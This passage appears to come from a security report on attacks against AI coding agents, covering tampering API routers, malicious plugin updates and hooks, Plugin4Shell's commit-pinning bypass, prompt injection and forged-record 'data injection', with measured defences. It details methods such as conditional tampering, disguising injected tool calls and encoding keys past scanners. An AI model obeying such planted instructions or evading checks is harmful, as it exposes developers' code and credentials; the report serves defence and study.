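The counts also don't show who was responsible in each case. If a router buys its access from another router, the tampering or theft could have happened further along the route without the first operator's knowledge.

### Why testing a router proves little

Two of the nine routers hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only in projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent seemed to be running in "YOLO mode". In that mode the agent carries out commands without asking the user, so nobody is likely to see the changed command.

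More testing makes it easier to catch a router that tampers at random. If it changed 1% of tool calls, 300 independent tests would catch it about 95% of the time. But if a router tampers only with Rust projects, no number of tests on a Python project will expose it. The condition could also be a keyword, a time of day, a particular tool or a particular user, and no tester can try every combination. Nine is therefore a minimum, since some of the other 419 routers may tamper only under conditions the researchers didn't test.

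### When an honest router turns hostile

Liu and colleagues also set up deliberately insecure routers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses to see who would use them. Other operators found these decoys and added them to their own services. The decoys carried about 2 billion tokens, and 99 credentials were exposed across 440 Codex sessions. The developers in those sessions had chosen some other router and could not have known that their work passed through the decoys. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without approval, so a hostile owner of the decoys could have run almost anything on those machines without disguising the commands or limiting them to certain conditions.

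In a separate experiment, the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. The key then served 100 million tokens and exposed at least seven more Codex sessions to whoever held it. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or someone unrelated had used the key.

A company can avoid unknown resellers by running its own gateway, but someone who breaks into that gateway gains the same position. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws that could let an ordinary user of a LiteLLM gateway become its administrator and then run code on the server. One of the flaws was that LiteLLM did not properly confine custom guardrails, the code an organisation can add to check its traffic. Obsidian reported the flaws in February 2026, and a release on 25 April completed the fixes.

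An intruder with that much control could change the tool calls sent to every agent in the company. Unlike the poisoned LiteLLM packages of March, this attack requires no malicious release, so checking signatures and pinning versions would not reveal it. Employees would also have less reason to be suspicious than an anonymous reseller's customers, because their own company runs the gateway and may require them to use it.

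LiteLLM disclosed another flaw on 26 August. Any logged-in user could make the gateway send a request, along with the company's provider keys, to a server of the user's choosing. This exposed the keys but did not directly let the user rewrite other people's responses. Fixed versions had been available since 9 August, but upgrading does not cancel a stolen key. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* therefore advises companies to replace their provider keys if anyone they don't fully trust had access to an affected gateway.

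### Defences on the developer's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can set up without a provider's help. They used sample commands they had generated themselves, so rates in real use may differ.

| Defence | Changed commands | Swapped packages | Conditional attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block any site or package that is not on an approved list | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
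| Flag tool calls that look unusual | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Keep a log of every request and response | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The approved list did best. It wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate commands, and the blocked commands all downloaded installers from mirror sites the researchers had left off the list. The list has to cover packages as well as sites, because a swapped package comes from the same registry as the real one. But an attacker who knows about the list can put the malicious file on an approved site, or plant a script on the machine first and run it later with an innocent-looking command. When the researchers tried this, every sample got through.

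The second defence looks for features such as risky shell patterns and has no original command to compare against. It would wrongly interrupt an agent on about seven of every 100 legitimate tool calls. When the researchers tuned it to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 43.5% of the changed commands and almost none of the swapped packages. Swapped packages are hard to catch this way because an install command with one letter missing looks like any other install command.

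After an attack, a company can use a log to identify which sessions and passwords went through a bad router, but the log cannot stop the attack.

### How coding agents responded

The approved list did much worse in a later test. For *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 malicious tool calls, divided equally between running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and supply-chain attacks. They recorded agents working on three real bug reports, then replayed the sessions through their own router and inserted one malicious call at a random point in each replay. This gave 1,200 attacks for each setup.

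They also varied how well the router hid the change. The crudest method replaced the model's whole response with the malicious call, and the next added the call to the end of a genuine response. A more careful method used a language model to rewrite the accompanying explanation to match the new command. The most elaborate method ran the model twice in parallel, once with the malicious call in its prompt and once without. To avoid leaving an edited passage that would stand out, it chose each word by mixing the two sets of predictions, giving three quarters of the weight to the run whose prompt included the call. This probably isn't practical for a router that resells a closed model, because the provider would have to reveal the model's full predictions.

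Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the injected calls with any of the methods. In this first experiment the researchers had turned approvals off, as many developers do, so little could have stopped a command. The result reflects the agents' design more than their models' susceptibility to deception.

The tests of stricter settings are more informative, because the agents again blocked nothing. Claude Code has a planning mode in which it should only read files. This restriction is only an instruction in the model's prompt, so it did not stop the injected call, which did not come from the model. Some agents can also have a model review risky commands automatically, but the review requests went through the same router, which could interfere with them too.

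Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves commands one at a time, so their result of zero doesn't mean that a human reviewer would miss every rewritten command. A person might well notice a download from a strange site in the middle of a bug fix, but would be less likely to notice a missing letter in a package name.

The researchers then gave Claude Code two extra defences: an approved list and a separate model that reviewed commands before they ran. The ranges in the table cover the four ways of inserting a call.

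| Extra defence | Malicious calls blocked | Share of all blocked calls that were legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |

This list scored lower than the one that scored 100% mostly because the two were tested on different attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their list, which had the perfect score, on commands that downloaded or installed something. In the newer study, 123 of the 400 malicious calls wrote or edited a file, and a bug planted in a function contains no site or package name for a list to check. The exact percentages may not carry over to other projects, since the newer study used three tasks and ran each attack once per task.

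A more basic limitation is that a reviewing model cannot safely sit behind the same router, which could tamper with its responses too. The reviewers in this experiment therefore connected directly to their providers. Developers who use a router only to save money could do the same, but those who use one because they cannot get direct access to a provider would have to run a reviewing model on their own machine.

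The attacks may not lower the quality of the agent's work enough for users to notice. When Fu and colleagues used the crudest method on Claude Code, the share of tasks it completed fell by less than one percentage point with the two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with the other two models.

Luo and colleagues made the damage even harder to see by changing the code the agent was writing. Their router altered one part of the model's fix, then sent the draft back to the same model, at the user's expense, so that the explanation would match the altered code. On real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, the altered code failed a hidden security check but passed the public tests in 69.0% of cases. Such public tests check whether the program does its job, so they can miss a security flaw that doesn't change its normal behaviour.

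### Signed responses from the provider

All of these defences check whether a command looks safe, and none can verify that the model wrote it. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their models' tool calls. A provider would compute a signature from the tool call with a private key, and the agent would check it with the matching public key before running anything. In the earlier example, the signature would cover demo-charts, so the check would fail when the agent received demo-chart. The signed data would also include a random number chosen by the agent, so that a router could not reuse an old response. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, which lets a receiving server detect changes to a message.

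Honest routers also change responses, for instance by reformatting the data, and Luo and colleagues found that signing the whole response would make agents reject honest traffic. They sign only the parts that determine what the agent does, after converting them to a standard form. In their test on a widely used open-source router, this method caught every altered response, rejected no genuine ones and added 0.0167% to the response time.

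*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a different scheme that signs the response exactly as the provider sent it. This is simpler to specify, but any router that reformats responses would break the signature. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposed internet standard that anyone can submit.

A router might also remove the signature, which works if the agent accepts unsigned responses. Flores proposes that providers publish a statement that they sign every response, so that a missing signature counts as a warning.

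The developer's request also needs protection, because a router could replace it and the provider would then sign a response to the replacement. Flores's signature therefore includes a fingerprint of the request that the provider received. If it doesn't match the request the agent sent, the agent reports the difference but doesn't have to refuse the response, because many routers add instructions or tools for legitimate reasons. However, a malicious addition would produce the same report as a harmless one. Luo and colleagues reduce this risk further by having a small program on the developer's machine sign each outgoing request.

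Signatures would not stop a router from reading secrets in a request, because the router sees the request before the provider has anything to sign. They would not stop prompt injection either. If text in a bug report leads the model to issue a harmful command, the provider will sign that command as the model's genuine output. Flores acknowledges that a provider can also sign a false statement about which model produced a response, although the customer would then have lasting evidence of the lie.

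No major provider appears to offer signed tool calls yet. Liu and colleagues knew of none in April 2026. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which its author revised in October, still describes signing as something providers have to add and router operators cannot.

Xie and colleagues designed a router called AEGIS that needs no help from the provider. The part that handles readable text runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the code in the enclave. A program on the developer's machine sends data only if this matches the fingerprint of published code that the developer or a coding agent has reviewed. In tests, AEGIS blocked all four of the attacks that Liu and colleagues describe, including the theft of secrets, and added about six milliseconds per request. The operator could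 still see the size and timing of each message, and the protection depends on nobody breaking the hardware's isolation.

Such a system could let an honest operator prove to developers what its router does, which outside testing cannot establish. A dishonest reseller has no reason to install it. The proof covers only a router that connects directly to the provider. If the next hop is another router, that router would also need an enclave, an extension that Xie and colleagues leave for future work.

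## Plugins, skills and instruction files as attack routes

A plugin becomes part of an agent, whereas a router sits between the agent and its model. A plugin usually gets the same access to files, passwords and internal systems as the developer who runs the agent, so careful companies review plugins before allowing them. Two pieces of research from September 2026 showed how a plugin could change after that review without anyone approving the new version.

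### What a plugin adds to an agent

Developers find plugins in marketplaces, which are catalogues that list each plugin and where to fetch it, often a Git repository. A plugin that keeps a team's code tidy might include a skill that describes the team's preferred style. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task. The plugin might also include a hook that runs a formatting program each time the agent edits a file, and the address of an MCP server that looks up documentation.

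The model reads skills and decides what to do with them. The agent's software runs hooks automatically, so the model doesn't choose the commands, and they may never appear in its context. MCP servers often run on someone else's machine, and the model receives only their tool descriptions and responses.

Even a full review at installation covers only what the plugin does at that time. An update can add a new skill or hook, and the MCP server can change without a plugin update. Red Hat (2026) notes that what a server returns can be changed without a commit, a review or automated tests.

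### Skills and other instruction files

A skill's main file, SKILL.md, is ordinary text. Red Hat explains that its contents enter Claude's context and become part of the model's instructions. A few sentences added to an otherwise useful skill could tell the agent to read private files or contact an outside server. The model is likely to treat those sentences as legitimate because the user chose to install the skill. Guidance files in pull requests benefited from similar trust in the GitInject tests.

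Red Hat calls skills the one part of a plugin with no automated defence. Scanners for agent add-ons exist, but malicious instructions in plain English are hard for them to detect. In the code-tidying plugin, for example, an instruction to read every configuration file before formatting could be legitimate or the first step of a theft.

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* describes two earlier studies by the company of how malicious skills spread. In the first, its researchers published a malicious skill that went viral and gave them control of more than 26,000 agents. The second concerned 925 skills already in use on 134,000 agents. An attacker could hijack these skills by taking over the repositories behind them. Both agent counts come from the company, which sells protection for agent add-ons.

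Instruction files can also reach an agent without a plugin. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier examples. In March 2025, Pillar Security disclosed a backdoor that used rules files, which give Copilot and the code editor Cursor standing guidance for a project. In February 2026, Check Point Research reported that Claude Code's project files could make it run an attacker's code and leak API tokens. A developer can pick up files like these just by downloading someone else's project.

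### How Plugin4Shell got around pinning

Marketplaces guard against hijacked repositories by pinning each plugin to a reviewed commit. Git computes a commit's 40-character hash from its contents, so changing the files changes the hash.

Plugin4Shell is a flaw that let a plugin's owner bypass commit pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR Security found that the agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked which commit they received.

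Git lets users request a version of the code by hash or by branch name, and it allows a branch name that looks exactly like a hash. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git picks the branch when a name could mean either. An attacker could therefore create a branch named after the pinned hash, put different code on it and make it the repository's default branch. The agent would install the attacker's code and report that it had installed the pinned version.

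The mistake in Gemini CLI was slightly different. The tool fetched the correct commit but then selected it using a temporary label that Git gives to whatever it has just downloaded. A default branch with the same name took precedence, so the correct code never reached the disk.

Both failures came from trusting a name lookup, while Git's hashes were sound. According to Constantin, one line of code can fix this by comparing the installed commit with the pinned one and stopping if they differ.

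#### Who was exposed

An attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) lists three ways this could happen: the plugin's author could turn malicious, someone could steal a maintainer's account, or the repository could change hands. The attack could work even if the marketplace's operators were honest. AIR Security calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything. According to *Plugin4Shell*, this is true when automatic updates are on.

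AIR Security says that anyone who installs marketplace plugins in one of these agents is exposed, but Claude Code, Codex and Copilot users whose plugins all came from GitHub were probably safe from this particular attack. According to AIR Security's own report, GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the first version of the trick works only for plugins hosted elsewhere. The agents officially support other hosts, and a marketplace that banned those hosts would lose legitimate plugins.

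GitHub's rule doesn't protect Gemini CLI users, because the branch name in that version of the attack doesn't look like a hash. Gemini CLI therefore has the widest exposure of the agents, and Google has decided not to fix it.

Plugin4Shell was new because the same mistake in four competing products defeated the precaution that careful users relied on. AIR Security also calls it the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, but that claim is hard to defend given the malicious Amazon Q release of July 2025 and the company's own earlier work on hijacked skills.

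#### How the vendors responded

AIR Security found the flaw in May 2026, told all four vendors in June and published on 17 September. The table combines its account with what Digital Matters found on the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the flaw |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR Security verified on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
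| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about checking the installed commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | The move of consumer users to another tool, Antigravity CLI |

Anthropic was the quickest and confirmed its fix to the researchers on 17 June. But its release notes listed nine items on matters such as dropped connections and scrolling and did not mention the fix, so a company that relies on them to decide when to update had no reason to hurry. Anthropic had handled RyotaK's permission bypass in much the same way in January.

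Google told AIR Security on 4 August that it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not patch it. This is a poor answer for anyone who still installs plugins through the tool, because the fix is small.

According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool, later changes to a plugin repository's branches could not affect a pinned plugin, but this was untrue while the flaw remained.

As of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, according to a report by The Hacker News that Digital Matters cites.

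### Hooks that arrive in an update

Even perfect pinning protects users only until someone accepts a new version. Li and colleagues studied an attack that exploits this limit without needing a bug. The attacker publishes a harmless plugin, waits for people to install it, and later releases an update under the same name with a new or changed hook.

An update to a test plugin for Claude Code added three hooks. Claude Code loaded all three without notifying the user or asking for approval. It treated the user's original approval of the plugin as approval of any commands in later versions.

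The attacker in this study controls only the plugin's name, description, version and hook settings. They cannot see the victim's machine, plant text for the model, force anyone to install the plugin or trigger a particular event. The researchers' attack program, HookPry, first chooses a name and description likely to appear in many different searches, so that people find the harmless version. It then looks for the weakest point in the agent's handling of hooks, and finally translates one attack into the format each agent uses.

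To compare possible weak points, the researchers defined a "trust gap":

G = O × (λr·R − λv·V − λa·A)

R is how much a hook can do at that point, V is how strictly the agent checks it beforehand, and A is whether the user has to approve that particular hook. O is whether a harmless test hook can be reliably observed there, and the λ terms are weights. A large gap means a hook gets a lot of power after little scrutiny. A vendor can reduce the gap by checking hooks more strictly, asking for approval of each new one, or giving them less power.

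#### Results by agent

The researchers wrote 40 attack cases with ten aims, such as collecting passwords, altering source code or changing the agent's own settings to gain more permissions. They ran every case on 25 combinations of agent and model, for a total of 1,000 runs. Each run took place in a temporary environment with fake files and credentials. A separate program checked the results, and a run counted as a success only if the full intended effect had occurred.

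| Agent | Runs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 160 | 52.5% |
| Codex CLI | 160 | 65.0% |
| OpenHarness | 120 | 71.7% |
| OpenClaw | 160 | 81.9% |
| OpenCode | 160 | 90.6% |
| WorkBuddy | 120 | 90.8% |
| Hermes | 120 | 92.5% |

Overall, 770 runs succeeded, 34 partly succeeded and 196 failed. No agent explicitly blocked a run. Most of the attacks that fell short did so because the hook never started, which happened in about 18% of all runs. In most of the remaining attacks that fell short, the hook started but was limited by restrictions, such as those on network connections or on which files it could change.

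Those limits mattered much more for some aims than for others. Averaged across the seven agents, malicious hooks succeeded 93.5% of the time at gaining extra permissions, 85.0% at collecting credentials, and only 41.7% at setting up remote control of the machine. Attempts to persist across sessions never worked on Codex CLI and seldom did on Claude Code or OpenClaw, but always worked on OpenCode and WorkBuddy. However, an attacker who only wants a publishing token doesn't need to stay on the machine, and hooks on Claude Code collected credentials in 60.7% of runs.

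The model made little difference to attack success on the two best-known agents. Attacks on Codex CLI succeeded at the same rate with every model, and on Claude Code the success rates for different models had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. This is expected, because the agent's software starts the hook without involving the model. Success rates varied more on other agents. On OpenHarness, attacks succeeded in 62.5% of runs with GitHub Copilot and 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. Some hooks run only when the agent uses a particular tool, and models differ in how often they use it.

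Small differences between agents deserve little weight, partly because the paper's numbers are sometimes inconsistent. For attacks that hijack computing power on Claude Code, it reports success in every run but says the hook started only 87.5% of the time, and an attack cannot succeed if its hook never starts. The choice of cases also has a large effect on success rates. On a separate set of 50 targets, attacks through Claude Code hooks succeeded 92% of the time.

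These figures show how much protection remains after a victim has installed the plugin and accepted the update, and most of the agents had little. Li and colleagues assume both steps and didn't measure how often people take them, so the figures don't give the chance that a given developer will fall victim.

#### What scanners caught

The researchers then tested three scanners on 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, detected none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns, found 19 using five general rules. A set of eight rules that the researchers wrote for hooks found 20.

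Combining all three raised the total only to 21, leaving 19 plugins (47.5%) undetected. The two sets of rules missed nearly all the same plugins. None of the scanners raised a false alarm, but the harmless plugins were simple ones made for the test. Real plugins with complicated hooks would probably cause some false alarms.

The result is a reason for caution about relying on antivirus software, which looks for known malicious programs and has little to recognize in a short, newly written command. It is weaker evidence about commercial products designed for agent plugins, or about tools that monitor what a hook does when it runs, because the researchers tested neither.

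Asking the user to approve each new hook should work better. The researchers concluded from the design that the attack's success rate would fall to zero if Claude Code did not let new hooks inherit the plugin's earlier approval, but they did not test this on people. A developer who sees approval requests after every update may soon stop reading them.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to all the affected vendors and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper.

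### MCP servers that change without an update

Pinning cannot stop an MCP server on someone else's machine from changing its behaviour. A plugin can specify an exact server address, but as Red Hat points out, the user is still trusting whoever runs that server. In the code-tidying example, the documentation service could give accurate answers for months and then start returning instructions for the agent, without any change to the plugin's files.

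A malicious server like this usually depends on the model to carry out the attack, so it should be less reliable than a hook. Li and colleagues tested this indirectly by using Claude Code hooks to insert 50 malicious tool descriptions from an existing collection, MCPTox, into the model's context. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then chose whether to use the harmful tool. The attack worked in 28 cases (56%), compared with 46 (92%) when a hook carried it out directly.

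The model's role in the decision, which the researchers give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. In 12 of the 22 failures, the hook that was supposed to deliver the text never started. When it did start, 28 of 38 attacks (74%) succeeded, so the model was a fairly weak obstacle.

Other MCP servers run on the developer's machine. The agent's software starts them with a command stored in its settings, so anyone who can add an entry to those settings can run a program without manipulating the model. The npm packages that Endor Labs analysed added such entries. Practice Overflow's *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* describes a flaw in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, that let attackers do the same without a malicious package. Opening a malicious page silently registered the attacker's MCP server and ran commands. Windsurf fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-30615.

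Anthropic, which created the Model Context Protocol, did not change the software kit that starts these servers. It says this kind of connection is meant for trusted local development, and that developers are responsible for the consequences if their program lets someone tamper with its settings. Anthropic has a point, since the kit is designed to start whatever program the settings name. But Practice Overflow counts more than 30 disclosures related to this behaviour over five months, with at least ten rated high or critical, including one in LiteLLM. When so many developers make the same mistake with a shared component, a safer default would probably do more good than separate repairs to each product, as with the write-access check in Claude Code Action.

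## How to vet what an agent reads and limit what it can do

Suppose a public project has a bot that labels new issues, set up much as Cline's was. Any GitHub user can trigger it, the issue's text goes into the prompt, and the agent has a shell on a runner that shares a cache with the release workflow. Someone who tricks the model into following one instruction may be able to publish a release. The maintainers can redesign the bot so that the same person could at worst apply a wrong label, even if the model is just as easy to fool.

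### Who can write each input

The redesign starts with a list of everything that can influence a run and who can change it.

| Input | Who can change it | What the redesigned bot does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The issue's title and body | Anyone with a GitHub account | Classifies them |
| Comments on the issue | Anyone with a GitHub account | Ignores them |
| The author's name and role | GitHub records them, but an author's text can imitate such a record | Leaves any check on them to ordinary code |
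| The workflow file and its prompt | People with write access | Uses the reviewed version on the default branch |
| Guidance files such as AGENTS.md | Maintainers on the default branch, anyone in a pull request | Doesn't load them |
| Cached files | Any workflow that can write to the cache | Doesn't use them |
| The actions and programs in the workflow | Their publishers, and anyone who steals the publishers' credentials | Runs pinned versions |
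| The model's answer | The provider, any router on the way and, in effect, whoever wrote the issue | Checks it before acting |

Maintainers can easily overlook the last row. The answer comes from a service they chose, but a stranger's text helped shape it, so later steps should treat the answer as if the stranger had written it.

### Redesigning the bot

The table below adds one change at a time and shows the worst case at each stage, in which the attacker fully controls what the model does.

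| Change | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| None | Run code, steal the model key, poison the cache and reach a publishing token |
| Start the bot once per new issue, with a limit for each user | The same, but with fewer attempts |
| Load no guidance from unreviewed branches | The same, but only through the issue's text |
| Mark the issue's text as data | The same, whenever the model follows a planted instruction anyway |
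| Remove the tools and ask for one label from a fixed list | Return any text, which a careless script might run |
| Check the answer with ordinary code and apply the label in a separate job | Put any label on the list on that one issue |
| Leave out labels that start, approve or close anything | Apply a wrong label |

#### When the bot runs

OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends that workflows that respond to comments check that a trusted member of the organisation wrote the comment. A public triage bot can't use this check, because strangers write many of the issues it has to sort. Its maintainers can still set it to run only when someone opens an issue, and to read the title and body from GitHub's record of that event, so that nobody can swap the text after the run has started.

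GitHub Agentic Workflows can also limit how often each user starts a workflow. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, maintainers can allow between one and ten runs in a period of up to three hours. The limit reduces spending on the model and slows an attacker who wants to try many wordings, but an attacker with several accounts can get more runs because each account has its own limit.

For bots that run on pull requests, OWASP recommends requiring approval for every outside contributor. GitHub lets a project require approval only for first-time contributors, but OWASP warns that an attacker can get past this by submitting a harmless typo fix first.

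#### Where its guidance comes from

The labelling bot doesn't need the project's code, so the simplest choice is not to download the repository. The maintainers can describe their labels in the workflow's prompt, which only people with write access can change.

A bot that needs the code should download the default branch, where maintainers have reviewed the guidance files. It should also start each run in an empty folder. In OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues, the first run could leave a malicious guidance file for the second. GitHub notes that its safer download step doesn't stop a workflow from fetching a fork's code with an ordinary Git command. GitHub Agentic Workflows ignores pull requests from forks unless a maintainer allows them. It recognises forks by comparing the repositories' ID numbers, so an attacker can't avoid the check by renaming a fork (GitHub's *Security Best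 Practices*).

#### Marking the issue as data

Microsoft recommends that the prompt name every source the agent may read and state that all content from those sources is data from an untrusted author. The prompt should also give the agent one job and tell it to refuse anything else. The workflow can clean the issue's title and body, then put them in separate, clearly marked fields. The cleaning step in GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, disables user mentions and phrases that would automatically link to other issues, in case the bot repeats them (GitHub).

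#### One label from a fixed list

A model can choose a label without a shell, web access or permission to write files. This task therefore doesn't need an agent, since a model without tools doesn't count as one. The maintainers can remove all the tools and give the job no GitHub permissions, leaving only the key that the program needs to call the model.

The next instruction in the prompt is to return exactly one of eight labels, with no explanation. Maintainers might find an explanation useful, but an attacker could use it to publish a malicious link or anything private in the prompt. A choice among eight labels can carry at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), and this prompt contains nothing secret.

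#### Checking the answer

A hijacked model may return something other than the one label it was asked for, so a second job checks the answer with ordinary code and stops unless it exactly matches one of the eight label names. The code takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event. Google's sample script let the model supply the number, so a planted instruction could change the labels on someone else's issue. A separate step then applies the label, using a token that the model's job never had.

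Maintainers don't have to write all of this themselves, because GitHub Agentic Workflows includes a ready-made version, documented in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. By default, it labels only the issue that started the run and rejects labels that don't already exist. But it accepts up to five requests per run, with up to ten labels in each, and allows any existing label unless maintainers supply a list of allowed labels. For this bot, they should supply the list and reduce both limits to one.

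#### Labels that start other work

Some projects use labels as commands. In an example from GitHub's *LabelOps*, applying a "deploy" label starts a workflow. OWASP suggests using labels to approve outsiders' pull requests for testing. People with GitHub's triage role can apply labels, and so can a labelling bot, although OWASP says only people with write access can.

The bot should add labels with its workflow's own job token, because a label added that way doesn't trigger other workflows, while one added with a personal access token does (GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*). A scheduled workflow that searches for labelled issues would still find the label in either case, so the list of labels the bot may add should leave out any that start, approve or close something.

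GitHub also lets maintainers block labels by pattern, which suits projects with too many labels to list. A list of allowed labels is safer where practical, because the bot can't use a new command label until someone adds it to the list.

The attacker can now mislabel only an issue they opened themselves, and a misleading description could have had much the same effect. A genuine report could also get the wrong label if an honest user pastes an error log containing someone else's planted text. Maintainers should therefore not rely on the bot's label alone to decide which issues to read.

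### The Agents Rule of Two and least privilege

Microsoft recommends the Rule of Two from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three properties in a single session: untrusted input, access to anything sensitive, and the power to change state or communicate externally. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

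In Meta's example, a spam message could instruct an email assistant to forward private mail. The developer could limit the assistant to mail from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require a person to approve each draft. An agent that needs to read untrusted input, access private data, and communicate externally should not run without supervision.

The original triage bot had all three. The redesigned one still reads strangers' text and causes a small change, but it can no longer access anything sensitive.

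Deciding what counts as sensitive is harder than the rule implies. For example, Cline's bot seemed to hold only an API key until Khan traced the path through the cache. The rule also covers one session at a time, so it could miss a chain of two workflows like RyotaK's. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle that each component should get only the access its task requires.

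OWASP recommends starting every GitHub workflow with no permissions, adding what each job needs, and passing a secret only to the step that uses it. Microsoft also recommends giving each workflow its own key for each provider, with alerts for traffic spikes or requests from unfamiliar addresses. With separate keys, if someone steals the triage bot's model key, the maintainers can cancel it without stopping other workflows.

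Even narrow credentials usually allow more than a task requires. For example, the token that applies a label can also edit issues. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. In the triage bot, the code that checks the label determines which actions are authorised.

### Why warnings and scanners are not a boundary

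A warning in the prompt changes how likely the model is to obey a planted instruction, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do. Microsoft therefore calls such warnings "defense in depth", and David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about all such markings.

Microsoft's attack on Claude Code Action got past two protections that look for something suspicious, the model's refusals and GitHub's secret scanner. The planted text presented the theft as a routine review, so the model didn't refuse. It also told the model to write the key in a form the scanner didn't recognise. An attacker can keep changing the wording and the form of the key until neither protection finds anything suspicious.

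Scanners for incoming text have the same weakness. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta model trained to recognise prompt injection. It detected 326 of 935 planted instructions (34.9%). The scanner could add little protection in this test because the agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, obeyed only 0.2% of the instructions without any added defence.

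That is a very good result for the model, but the 935 attacks came from an existing benchmark, and a real attacker can write new ones. Warnings and scanners are still worth having because they take few resources, stop crude attempts, and make the rest easier to notice in the logs.

### Attacks that falsify data

Even a model that never obeyed a planted instruction could act on planted facts. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. Let I be the agent's instructions, T the data it can trust, such as GitHub's record of who wrote a comment, and U the untrusted data, such as the comment's text. An attacker adds A to the untrusted data. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as though A were part of its instructions:

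model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, it behaves as though A were part of the trusted data:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In one attack, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a maintainer recommended in an issue. The attacker has posted a comment there that imitates how GitHub's tools list comments, so it seems to contain a second comment from the maintainer, with the attacker's command in it. The agent runs that command as if it were the maintainer's fix. In another attack, a pull request's description imitates a record of the agent having already read the code. The agent reviews the harmless code in the fake record and moves to merge the real, malicious code. Both attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

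The imitation doesn't have to be exact. A conventional program would treat the wrong punctuation as ordinary text, but models often treat it as the start of a new record. Across six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, between 31.3% and 43.3% of attempts succeeded on data in JSON, a common format for such records.

#### How the defences compared

Choi and colleagues then ran 108 data attacks in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, where the agent, again using GPT-5.2, had tools for email, banking and similar tasks.

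| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% |
| Scan incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| Have a model check that each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Make a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Add a random code to the name of each data field | 28.7% |
| Have a separate model without tools read outside data | 25.0% |
| Track where data came from | 23.1% |
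| Limit each tool with a written policy | 22.2% |
| Track where data came from, including indirect influence | 0% |

The scanner caught none of the data attacks, because they contain no instructions for it to detect. The model that checked actions let 94 of the 108 through, since the agent was still doing the user's task. It flagged the other 14 for a person to review, but gave the right reason for only one.

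Random codes work well when the model has to look up a particular field, because an attacker can't guess the code that marks the real one. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted a related attack because it gives random identifiers to the buttons on a web page. Random codes did little to protect the agent when it had to add up a whole list, because it counted the false entry along with the rest.

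Only the strictest tracking of untrusted data stopped every attack, but it cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 86.5% without added defences to 36.5%. The agent completed 83.3% with random codes and 81.4% with tool policies. The less strict version of tracking may improve, because the researchers traced its failures to a bug that made it lose track of which data was untrusted.

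The attack was tested in a simulated office rather than a triage workflow, and vendors have released newer models since. It would probably still work on some of them, because models still receive trusted and untrusted data together. A false record might convince the model in the redesigned triage bot that a maintainer had already classified the issue, but the model could still only choose one of eight labels. If a bot's action should depend on who wrote something, ordinary code should get the author's name from GitHub and make that decision.

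### Human approval and its costs

The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked all asked for approval before running a command, but this gave little protection. Each agent explained its request using the false record, so the developer saw a plausible account of a maintainer's fix. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, asked before clicking on a page but didn't say what it was about to click.

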